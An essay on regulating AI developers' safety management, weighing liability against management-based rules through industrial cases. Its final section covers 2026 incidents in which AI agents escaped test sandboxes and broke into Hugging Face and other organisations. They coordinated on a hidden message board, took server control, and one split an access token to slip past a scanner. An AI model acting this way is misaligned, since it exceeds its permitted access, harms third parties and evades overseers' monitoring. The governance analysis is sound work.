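People who would rather target incidents usually argue that incidents are easier for a regulator to prove. Logs can show whether an AI agent opened files on another company's server, but two competent inspectors may disagree about whether the developer's management "gave safety sufficient priority". A company therefore can't be sure in advance that it is complying with a rule that requires such priority.

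Vague rules also make selective enforcement easier. If deadline pressure and frustrated engineers are normal in large companies, an inspector can find fault with almost any such company, so enforcement depends mostly on whom the government chooses to inspect. It could penalise a developer whose politics it disliked for defects that it overlooked elsewhere. A rule that applies only after an incident limits this discretion because the government must wait for one to occur, though it can still choose which incidents to pursue.

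Management-based requirements can also be costly. For example, HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments from companies that build, distribute or use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. They object mainly to how many companies the bill covered. Similar paperwork would be a much smaller burden for a company that spends $1 billion a year on research.

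Liability avoids many of these problems by leaving the choice of means to the company. If cutting a test network off from the internet would prevent more accidents than a new safety committee, the company can do that instead. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a qualified defence of negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He considers it flexible enough for systems that can do almost anything. Proving that an AI developer was careless would be difficult, so he proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a crime, victims should be able to go before a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

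Negligence law, like organisational regulation, can examine how a company is managed, though only after somebody has been hurt. To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a court has to look at how the company behaved, and "reasonable" is no more precise than "sufficient priority". Courts may also demand more than an industry's normal practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards can already acquire legal force as evidence of what a careful developer would do. They also cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that well-documented governance could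 reduce a company's exposure to liability.

Ramakrishnan himself identifies a more serious problem, which is that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate the risks that outsiders most need them to investigate, or at least not to tell anyone what they find. A developer that investigates whether its model deceives people, and finds that it does, has produced evidence for a future plaintiff. He thinks no change to the liability rules would adequately fix this, and concludes that regulation before any harm occurs is urgently needed. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise gives tort law an important but secondary role, and says administrative regulation would probably be the better choice if only one were possible.

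### Shavell's conditions

Economists' standard approach to this choice comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984). It identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they caused, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

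Companies usually understand their own activities better than a regulator does, which favours liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that the regulator can't tell companies apart and has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits the average company, so it is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. AI developers know more about their models than governments do, but they may underestimate the danger, and liability will then leave them taking too little care. Regulation can correct this if the government has information that they lack, such as how hard foreign spies are trying to steal the developers' models. Much of Shavell's objection doesn't apply to management-based regulation, because each company writes a plan for its own circumstances instead of meeting a uniform technical standard.

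The case for regulating AI developers is strongest when it rests on their limited ability to pay for harm, and Shavell's 1983 model shows why. Let *x* be a company's spending on safety, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that faces only liability can't lose more than it owns, *y*, and after an accident it has to pay only with probability *q*, so it will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*).

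If a developer with $200 billion in assets could cause a $2 trillion catastrophe, and there is an even chance that nobody would sue it, it will treat the harm as $100 billion, a twentieth of the true figure. If doubling its safety spending always halves the chance of an accident, it will spend about 22% of what it should, and an accident will be about 4.5 times as likely as it should be. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises for any company that can do far more damage than it can pay for. It hardly arises for an ordinary break-in, because a large developer can easily cover the loss.

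**Escaping suit.** Whether a developer is likely to escape suit depends on the kind of harm. An agent that breaks into a server leaves traces, and the owner may well find out whose agent it was. The victims of an engineered disease would struggle to show which AI model, if any, had helped design it. If a thief built a harmful system from a developer's stolen secrets, the people it harmed might never learn where it came from. In all these cases the developer holds much of the evidence. This condition therefore favours regulation for misuse and theft. For accidents that leave a clear trail, it favours liability, or at least doesn't count against it.

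A regulator has to check on companies whether or not they do any harm, while a court examines only those that have. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, sees this lower cost as a basic advantage of the negligence rule. The saving is large when there are millions of drivers to watch and only a few crash. It is much smaller at the AI frontier, where Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies. A shortage of officials who understand the technology is the more pressing problem, and a regulator that had to inspect every business using AI would soon run out of such officials.

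Shavell's conditions thus support regulation for catastrophes and liability for smaller harms that victims can trace and companies can afford. A government can also use both, which is generally best in the 1983 model. The regulatory standard can then be lower than if it stood alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. But when companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, or are very unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and the government has to rely on regulation alone. This may well be the case for AI catastrophes.

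### Letting an incident trigger a review of the organisation

A regulator can also combine the two targets by using an incident as the trigger for examining the organisation. The Baker Panel's review of BP's refineries came about in roughly this way, but only after the Texas City explosion. An AI regulator would want a much smaller event to prompt a review.

Coglianese and Crum come close to such a design when they argue that oversight should depend on past performance. If a developer's methods have already produced a system that leaks sensitive data, for instance, the regulator might monitor the developer more often, require it to disclose more test results, or insist on approving its management plan. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies a similar idea to liability. No court can make a developer pay for a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, so the article proposes making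 developers pay for having risked one when a smaller, related harm reveals the risk. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage in a way that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that larger risk was $100 million, which a court could add to the damages. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk while it could still pay, but someone would have to persuade the court that the 1 in 10,000 estimate was sound.

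The law could list in advance the events that trigger a review of a developer, such as an AI agent reaching a system outside its test environment, or the developer releasing a model without a test that its own safety framework requires. After such an event, reviewers would gain access to budgets, internal messages and staff, and would look for a systemic deficiency. They would need to be free to report that they had found none. This reduces the danger of selective enforcement, because the government couldn't begin a review just because it dislikes a company. Developers that had no triggering event would also face a lighter burden than under constant inspection.

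Regulation triggered by incidents depends on somebody noticing and reporting them, and the trigger can punish the wrong company. Suppose two developers each have ten near misses a year, and the careful one detects and reports eight while the careless one detects and reports two. If five reports trigger a review, only the careful developer will be reviewed, and staff at both will soon learn that it is easier not to notice near misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for harm that AI causes after release, and Coglianese and Crum point to the anonymous channel that the US aviation regulator offers to people who see a pilot behaving dangerously. In either system, lawmakers could exempt honest reports of near misses from penalties and punish concealment heavily, but a review would still take up the company's time and embarrass it.

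Another gap is that the first serious incident may be the catastrophe. The law would therefore need some requirements that apply from the start, including a record of near misses, because without one nothing would trigger a review. Kierans and colleagues suggest a different incentive for good practice. A federal body would certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would get a liability cap modelled on the one American law has given nuclear operators since 1957. That might attract companies that would oppose a mandate. As Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, though, a cap limits what the company pays and not the damage, so by Shavell's reasoning it also weakens the company's incentive to take care. Certification would have to improve safety by more than the weaker incentive reduced it.

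A regulator could also choose some developers for review at random. With eight developers, one review every three months would cover them all in two years, including those that never reported anything. This would supply the comparison group that accident inquiries lack. If reviewers found that team leaders waived security checks as often at developers without serious incidents as at developers with them, they would have reason to doubt that the waivers had caused the incidents.

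## What happened when other industries were made to manage safety?

For decades, several industries have had rules about how companies manage their own risks, but researchers have seldom measured the results well. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report for regulators of pipelines, oil rigs and similar operations, reports a lack of systematic research on which kinds of regulation work in which conditions. The best-measured case is a group of American laws on toxic chemicals. Pollution is easier to study than accidents because a factory releases some every year and, in the United States, often has to report how much.

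### Plans that nobody had to follow

In the early 1980s residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade the state seemed likely to ban or phase out many chemicals. To avoid that, industry negotiated the milder Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 with environmental campaigners. As Coglianese and Nash (2006) explain in *Management-Based Strategies*, a firm has to analyse how toxic chemicals move through its plant, write a plan for using less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but the firm doesn't have to carry out the plan.

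Fourteen states adopted laws of this type. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes at plants under a planning law with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Those under a planning law cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The effect faded after about six years.

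A likely reason the optional plan had an effect is that writing one led managers to notice wasteful practices that were cheap to fix. After a few years, they had probably fixed most of them. If so, planning laws work best where carelessness has been costing companies money, and do much less where safety costs more than it saves.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) suggests a smaller effect. It studied nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes in general reduced annual releases by 11–15%. Both studies rely on companies' own reports. A related working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether the regulator can verify the reports. A plant that starts measuring its leaks properly may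 report higher releases even as its actual releases fall.

A 10–30% reduction in pollution is well worth having because every pound avoided does some good. The same reduction in the risk of a catastrophe would be less reassuring. A company with a 1% chance of causing one would still have a 0.7% chance after a 30% reduction.

### Safety programmes at work

Since 1991, California has required employers to run a written injury-prevention programme. They must look for hazards and correct them, train their staff, and investigate injuries. Mendeloff and colleagues evaluated this rule for the research institute RAND in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012).

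State inspectors cited employers for breaking the rule in about a quarter of inspections. Usually they objected only to the lack of a proper written programme, which cost the employer $150 on average. In about 5% of inspections, they cited employers for failing to do what the programme was for, such as training workers or investigating injuries. Injury rates at those businesses fell by more than 20% over the next two years, but the researchers found no comparable improvement where inspectors had cited only the written programme.

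Part of the fall might have happened anyway, since inspectors often visit after an accident and businesses tend to do better after an unusually bad year. The contrast is still useful because both groups of employers had broken the same rule, but inspectors had checked more than the paperwork in only one group.

Coglianese and Nash describe a similar gap between paperwork and results at British industrial sites. Sites with a formal environmental management system kept better records and trained their workers more than similar sites without one, yet had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Most of the larger studies that Coglianese and Nash review do associate such systems with less pollution. But companies often choose to adopt them, so the system may be a sign of good management rather than its cause. Louisiana-Pacific, a wood-products company that is a well-known success story, introduced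 its system after the federal government sued it over unlawful emissions.

The fall in Californian injuries is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. BP's injury rate was improving before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, and the National Academies give the same warning about injury rates on offshore platforms.

*Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, an article by Coglianese and Nash based on a conference of researchers and officials, concluded that such strategies can help but are too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment. One study it discusses, by Robert Kagan and colleagues, suggests a reason. It found that managers of pulp and paper mills ranged from "true believers", who looked for ways to go beyond the law, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic legal obligations. A duty to plan probably helps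 most at the companies in between.

### Norway's duty to have a sound culture

Norway went further and made culture itself a legal duty. Since 2002, its rules for the petroleum industry have required companies to encourage a sound health, safety and environment culture in all phases and areas of their work. The duty is now in Section 15 of *The framework regulations* (2010) from Havtil, the industry's safety regulator, which was called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024. Section 15 requires companies to encourage this culture through continuous work to reduce risk, which an inspector can look for. It doesn't specify how sound the culture has to be or how anyone should measure it.

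Two accidents at Statoil, the state-controlled oil company, show how the regulator has handled organisational failings. In November 2004 Statoil lost control of a well at its Snorre A platform, and gas came up through the seabed underneath. Most of the 216 people on board left by helicopter, while a small crew stayed and stopped the flow. The gas never caught fire. The regulator's investigators identified 28 breaches of the rules, including poor planning and risk assessment, and Statoil then had outside researchers examine the underlying causes.

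In May 2010 Statoil lost control of another well, at Gullfaks C. This time the regulator ordered the company to obtain an independent assessment of why its measures after earlier incidents, including Snorre A, had not had the desired effect. The order addressed a systemic deficiency about as directly as a regulator can. The regulator also didn't have to argue about whether Statoil's culture was "sound", because the company had plainly failed to learn what it had promised to learn.

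The same history is evidence against the duty, which had been in force for more than eight years when the second well failed. In 2019, Norway's Office of the Auditor General reported on the regulator's supervision, mainly from 2013 to 2017. It found that the supervision sometimes had limited effect on companies, and that the regulator did too little to check whether they had corrected the faults it identified. No one can say how much worse Norwegian safety would have been without the duty, because it applied to every company on the shelf at once.

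So the legal duty gives a regulator a good reason to ask about the organisation, and gives companies weaker grounds to object that their culture is a private matter. There is little evidence that the duty does more than this by itself.

### How American nuclear inspectors handle culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's reactors, so it could probably enforce a rule on safety culture better than most regulators, but it chose to issue a policy statement instead. The 2011 statement lists nine traits of a sound safety culture, including an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. The NRC expects the companies it licenses to develop these traits, but it can't punish anyone for violating the statement because it is not a regulation.

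The NRC's practice stems more from an earlier near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a football in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, designed to resist corrosion rather than hold the reactor's pressure, had prevented a serious loss of coolant.

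Warning signs had been visible for years. Rust-coloured deposits had run down the lid, and staff had photographed them in 2000. Filters in the air monitors, which normally lasted about a month, had begun to clog every day or two. Staff changed the filters more often and the plant kept running, a clear case of normalisation of deviance. The owner, FirstEnergy, later concluded that management had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy regulators, so people had come to accept degraded equipment.

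The NRC was also partly at fault. It regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it asked fewer questions. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks in the lid, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency made this decision largely out of concern for the owner's finances.

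Once the damage was known, the NRC had powerful leverage because FirstEnergy couldn't restart the reactor without its approval. The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced much of the management and had outsiders assess the plant's culture. When the NRC allowed a restart in March 2004, it ordered further annual independent assessments for five years.

Since 2006 the NRC has also considered safety culture in its routine inspections. If an inspector finds a valve in the wrong position, for example, the inspector first records it as a technical fault under an existing rule. If the fault arose because the crew skipped the written procedure, the inspector then tags the finding with that contributing cause, chosen from a standard list of aspects of safety culture. Under the original system, four findings with the same tag within a year could lead the NRC to identify a wider problem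 and press the company to deal with it. A plant whose overall performance becomes poor enough faces direct questions about its culture. In the worst cases, the NRC expects an outside assessment and also sends its own team to examine the plant's culture.

An inspector using this method infers culture from patterns in faults that they would have had to record anyway, so they don't have to judge anyone's attitudes. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, though, and a plant with lax inspectors will show few patterns. No one can say how many accidents the method has prevented, because serious ones were already very rare. But unlike Norway's rule, it specifies what an inspector who suspects a bad culture should write down.

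The method also needs a detailed technical rulebook and inspectors on site. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant, and they can compare what they see with thousands of pages of requirements. Without those requirements, the inspector in the example would have had no basis for a finding about the valve, so there would have been nothing to tag.

### Making executives answerable by name

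British bank regulators have tried to influence management by holding individual managers responsible. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016.

Under the regime, a bank needs the regulators' approval for each senior manager. It must give them a statement of what that person is responsible for and a map of how responsibilities are divided, so that every important area is assigned to someone. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the manager in charge of that area if they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government had wanted managers to have to prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped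 this before the regime began.

Regulators have punished few senior managers under these rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. He kept his job. In 2023, seven years after the regime began, one of the regulators fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that a supplier was ready for a move to new computer systems. The move went badly wrong in 2018 and locked many customers out of their accounts.

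The second case is the closer parallel to AI safety. Nobody accused Abarca of dishonesty, and the regulator could name what he should have done, which was to get better assurance from the supplier before the launch. Someone who approves the release of an AI model may similarly have to choose between asking for another check and keeping to the release date.

The regime may have worked despite producing only a handful of fines, since an effective deterrent leaves few people to punish. In a 2020 review, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms have good reason to tell their supervisor this. The regime's effect is also hard to isolate, because all the banks came under it on the same day, while other reforms to pay and capital were also changing how they behaved.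 By July 2025 the government was proposing to make the regime less burdensome, partly because approvals took so long.

The regime probably makes it harder for an executive to claim afterwards that a problem was someone else's responsibility. It may also make executives more defensive. A manager who can be fined for failing to take reasonable steps has an incentive to take them, and an equal incentive to collect documents that will later make it look as if they did.

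### The cap on Wells Fargo

The strongest sanction in this group is the Federal Reserve's limit on the size of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks. The bank's staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, which was about three days' profit.

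In February 2018, the Federal Reserve prohibited Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its board's oversight and its risk management. The bank had to submit plans, carry them out and have a third party review the results. The Federal Reserve would decide when the bank had done enough.

Wells Fargo's managers at first expected the cap on the bank's assets to last a year or two, but it lasted until June 2025. During that time the bank's assets hardly changed, while JPMorgan Chase's grew by about 70%. Wells Fargo hired a chief executive from outside and, by its own account, added about 10,000 people to risk and control work and spent about $2.5 billion more on it each year.

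A fine is over once the company has paid it, and managers can treat it as a cost of doing business. The cap on the bank's growth became more expensive with every quarter that the bank failed to satisfy its supervisor. It also restricted the growth that the sales targets were meant to produce. It is one of the few sanctions that turn production pressure into a reason to improve safety, because an executive who wanted the bank to grow needed better controls first.

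The Wells Fargo case shows that a government can cap the growth of one of the world's largest companies for seven years over its management without causing it to collapse. One case can't show that such caps generally work, and the results here were slow and incomplete. In December 2022, almost five years into the cap, another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, and some of that conduct was recent. The cap also harmed people who had done nothing wrong, including customers who might have borrowed from the bank.

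### Boeing after the door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon. Everyone survived. Factory workers had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and somebody had put it back without its four retaining bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the panel.

Seven weeks later, an expert panel published a review of Boeing's safety culture that Congress had ordered after the two MAX crashes. The experts had done most of their work before the blowout, so hindsight influenced their findings less than it does in an accident inquiry. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed over 250 people.

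The experts found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing had the right documents, but its procedures were complicated and kept changing, and many employees couldn't explain their part in them. Some doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them. Boeing had reorganised the unit whose employees certify aircraft on the government's behalf, and the experts thought this left managers with fewer opportunities to retaliate against those employees, but still some. The experts made 53 recommendations.

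The FAA had already stopped Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month. It demanded a plan for improving quality, put more inspectors in the factories and tracked measures such as how much work Boeing was doing out of sequence. In October 2025 it raised the limit to 42. The limit works much like the cap on Wells Fargo, except that the FAA could inspect what Boeing was making. The limit may well have improved the factories, but it is too early to tell whether Boeing will still resist schedule pressure once the limit no longer holds back production.

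In 2021 the Justice Department agreed to postpone prosecuting Boeing for deceiving the FAA about the MAX, on condition that the company improved its compliance programme. Boeing had no independent monitor under the agreement. A court-ordered monitor would have added an outsider with a wider view of the company. The door plug blew out two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme.

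In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to the court having too little say in choosing and supervising the monitor, and to a clause about diversity in the selection. In May 2025 the Justice Department reached a new agreement with Boeing that avoided a conviction. Instead of accepting a monitor, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant who would report to the government. O'Connor thought this agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he concluded that he had no legal basis for refusing.

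The Boeing case therefore doesn't show whether such a monitor would have worked. It does show how easily negotiators can drop a monitor when it is part of a settlement and not a standing legal requirement. By the end, nearly two years after the blowout, there was broad agreement that Boeing's safety culture had been deficient, but the company still had no court-ordered outside monitor.

### The conditions that recur

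Management rules seem to have done most where somebody checked what people did as well as what they wrote. The California inspections support this, and the Norwegian auditors complained that such checking was too rare. The checkers also needed other rules to rely on. Carrigan and Harrington (2015) observe in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* that some of the clearest evidence for alternatives to conventional regulation comes from cases that combined the two. The National Academies consider American pipeline rules a good example of such a mixture. Operators must protect steel pipes against corrosion by a prescribed method, because engineers understand corrosion well, but they write their own programmes for preventing damage by diggers and ploughs, because that risk varies from place to place.

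The third condition is that the regulator keeps its leverage until the company has changed. The NRC could keep a reactor shut, the Federal Reserve could stop a bank from growing and the FAA could limit production. None of them had to work out a fine large enough to deter a huge company. A planning law without this leverage can still produce improvements, as Bennear found, but companies may stop once they have made the cheap ones.

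Some features of frontier AI developers would make such regulation easier. There are few of them, they employ people capable of good risk analysis, and they want to grow, so limits on training or releasing new models would hurt them. They also fit well with the theory in *Management-Based Regulation*, where Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules about management suit industries whose firms differ from one another and whose results a regulator can hardly monitor.

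That second feature is also a serious problem, because a regulator that can't monitor results can't tell whether its rules are working. Bennear could evaluate the planning laws only because factories reported their releases every year, in states with and without such laws. There is no comparable measure of the danger an AI developer creates. Technical standards are also much less developed than in nuclear power or aviation, so an inspector who saw something worrying would often have no specific breach to record. And American developers don't need a licence to train or release a model, so no agency has the kind of routine power to delay them that the NRC had over Davis-Besse.

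The comparisons can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that it is useful to learn why a policy that succeeded in one setting would fail in the new one. Here the main reason might be one a legislature could fix by writing technical rules, hiring inspectors and giving them the power to delay a release.

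The time a company needs to fix its management is harder to legislate for. Davis-Besse needed two years before it could restart, and Wells Fargo needed more than seven to satisfy its supervisor, while a frontier AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year. A regulator that found a systemic deficiency at such a developer would have to decide what the developer could keep building while it improved its management.

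## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about how AI developers are run?

In July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. These incidents offer the best evidence so far of how such companies manage dangerous work, because OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what went wrong. However, the companies wrote most of those accounts themselves. OpenAI's staff had seen smaller escapes before one of the incidents, the breach of Hugging Face, but Barkett and colleagues lacked evidence of this when they cited the breach as a sign of false assurance.

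### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents got out through flaws in a server that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 production servers belonging to Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets.

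Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after they had first got in. It had started investigating because of an alert that the agents were breaking into its own systems, not because of the attack on Hugging Face.

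OpenAI had received several warnings before the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, on which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
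- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the software server, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Within about a day, agents were on the internet again by a new route. OpenAI had treated the July compromise as a software flaw, which it repaired and reported to the manufacturer. In James Reason's terms, this fixed one "token" of a more general "type" of failure, because OpenAI's agents still looked for flaws whenever they got stuck.

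The on-call staff deserve some sympathy, because ExploitGym is a test of hacking and an alert that its agents were hacking something may not have looked strange. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, so it is hard to say how much this one should have stood out.

Responders identified the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use a month earlier. Yet OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Nobody seems to have hidden anything, so this is a much better example of structural secrecy than the public resignations that Barkett and colleagues relied on.

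OpenAI also had a warning from a different part of the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the breach, describes a model that staff had been using internally for very long tasks. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on an internal chat system. On another occasion it split an access token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused the model's use, built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, and restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared.

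One part of OpenAI had learned that persistent models break out of sandboxes and had built a system to catch them, but the hacking tests in July ran without any such protection. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI admits it already had software for checking the reasoning its models write down as they work, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and calls a human.

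This is the strongest evidence of a systemic deficiency in the OpenAI case. As with Chernobyl's control rods, people in one place knew of a flaw, but that knowledge did not help elsewhere. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

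### What the investigators left out

OpenAI's technical report explains the agents' behaviour at length but hardly explains what managers did. It traces the breach to impossible exercises, agents that wouldn't give up, and training that had sometimes rewarded them for tampering with their surroundings. It also lists the security controls that failed. OpenAI presents these as technical lessons and says it is reviewing its response procedures separately.

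The report doesn't identify the executive or team responsible for keeping the agents contained, and the promised reforms suggest that this responsibility may not have been clearly assigned. OpenAI intends to specify which teams must respond when agents misbehave, and to "clarify decision rights" over matters such as pausing a test. OpenAI says its safety governance bodies, including a board committee, reviewed the investigation, but it doesn't say when that committee first heard about the message board.

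The two OpenAI documents differ slightly on blame. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. Only the blog post, the shorter document, contains this admission about how the company is run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

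Outsiders also investigated, but they addressed narrower questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had agreed seven questions with OpenAI, all about the models, the tests or the agents' conduct. These did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies or the warnings in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

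Some of the outside investigators' findings bear on management. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI nevertheless launched tens of thousands of agents on the full set at once, some with budgets that let them run for days. Neither report explains who made that decision or whether anyone reviewed it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

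According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that a full investigation should trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures address the root causes. That would go much deeper than the August inquiry, but it would still mostly examine models. The Rogers Commission learned why NASA launched *Challenger* by questioning the people in the meeting. There is no comparable testimony from the people who let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June, so the public can't tell whether they were short of time, worried about a deadline, or simply mistaken.

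### Anthropic and the contractor's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In one, a model published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real computers ran it.

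All three cases arose in test environments built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connection beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't detected the break-ins either. This weakens the argument for leaving such incidents to the courts, because victims can't sue over break-ins they don't know about.

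Anthropic's account of the organisational causes is franker than OpenAI's, but neither names who was responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, calls the incidents partly "a failure of operational security" and concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic had begun a large security drive in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while its product teams paused most new features. The drive showed management commitment, but it concentrated on protecting Anthropic's own systems, and the company says it overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

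The same post says that Anthropic's internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they happened on somebody else's machines. This is true only if supervising a contractor isn't part of a company's security. The models, the instructions and the decision to run the tests were all Anthropic's.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a separate failure, in which the company left safeguards off the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, "did not consider" those platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. The two failures were different and happened in different places, but both were where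 contractors used Anthropic's models. As with NASA's two shuttle accidents, the repetition suggests a systemic deficiency rather than bad luck.

After the incidents, Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked contractors that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, check that each exercise is solvable, state in the instructions what is off limits, and monitor the model throughout. These practices directly address the failures in the Irregular cases. But they are still requests from a customer to its suppliers, who can't easily check whether Anthropic does its own share.

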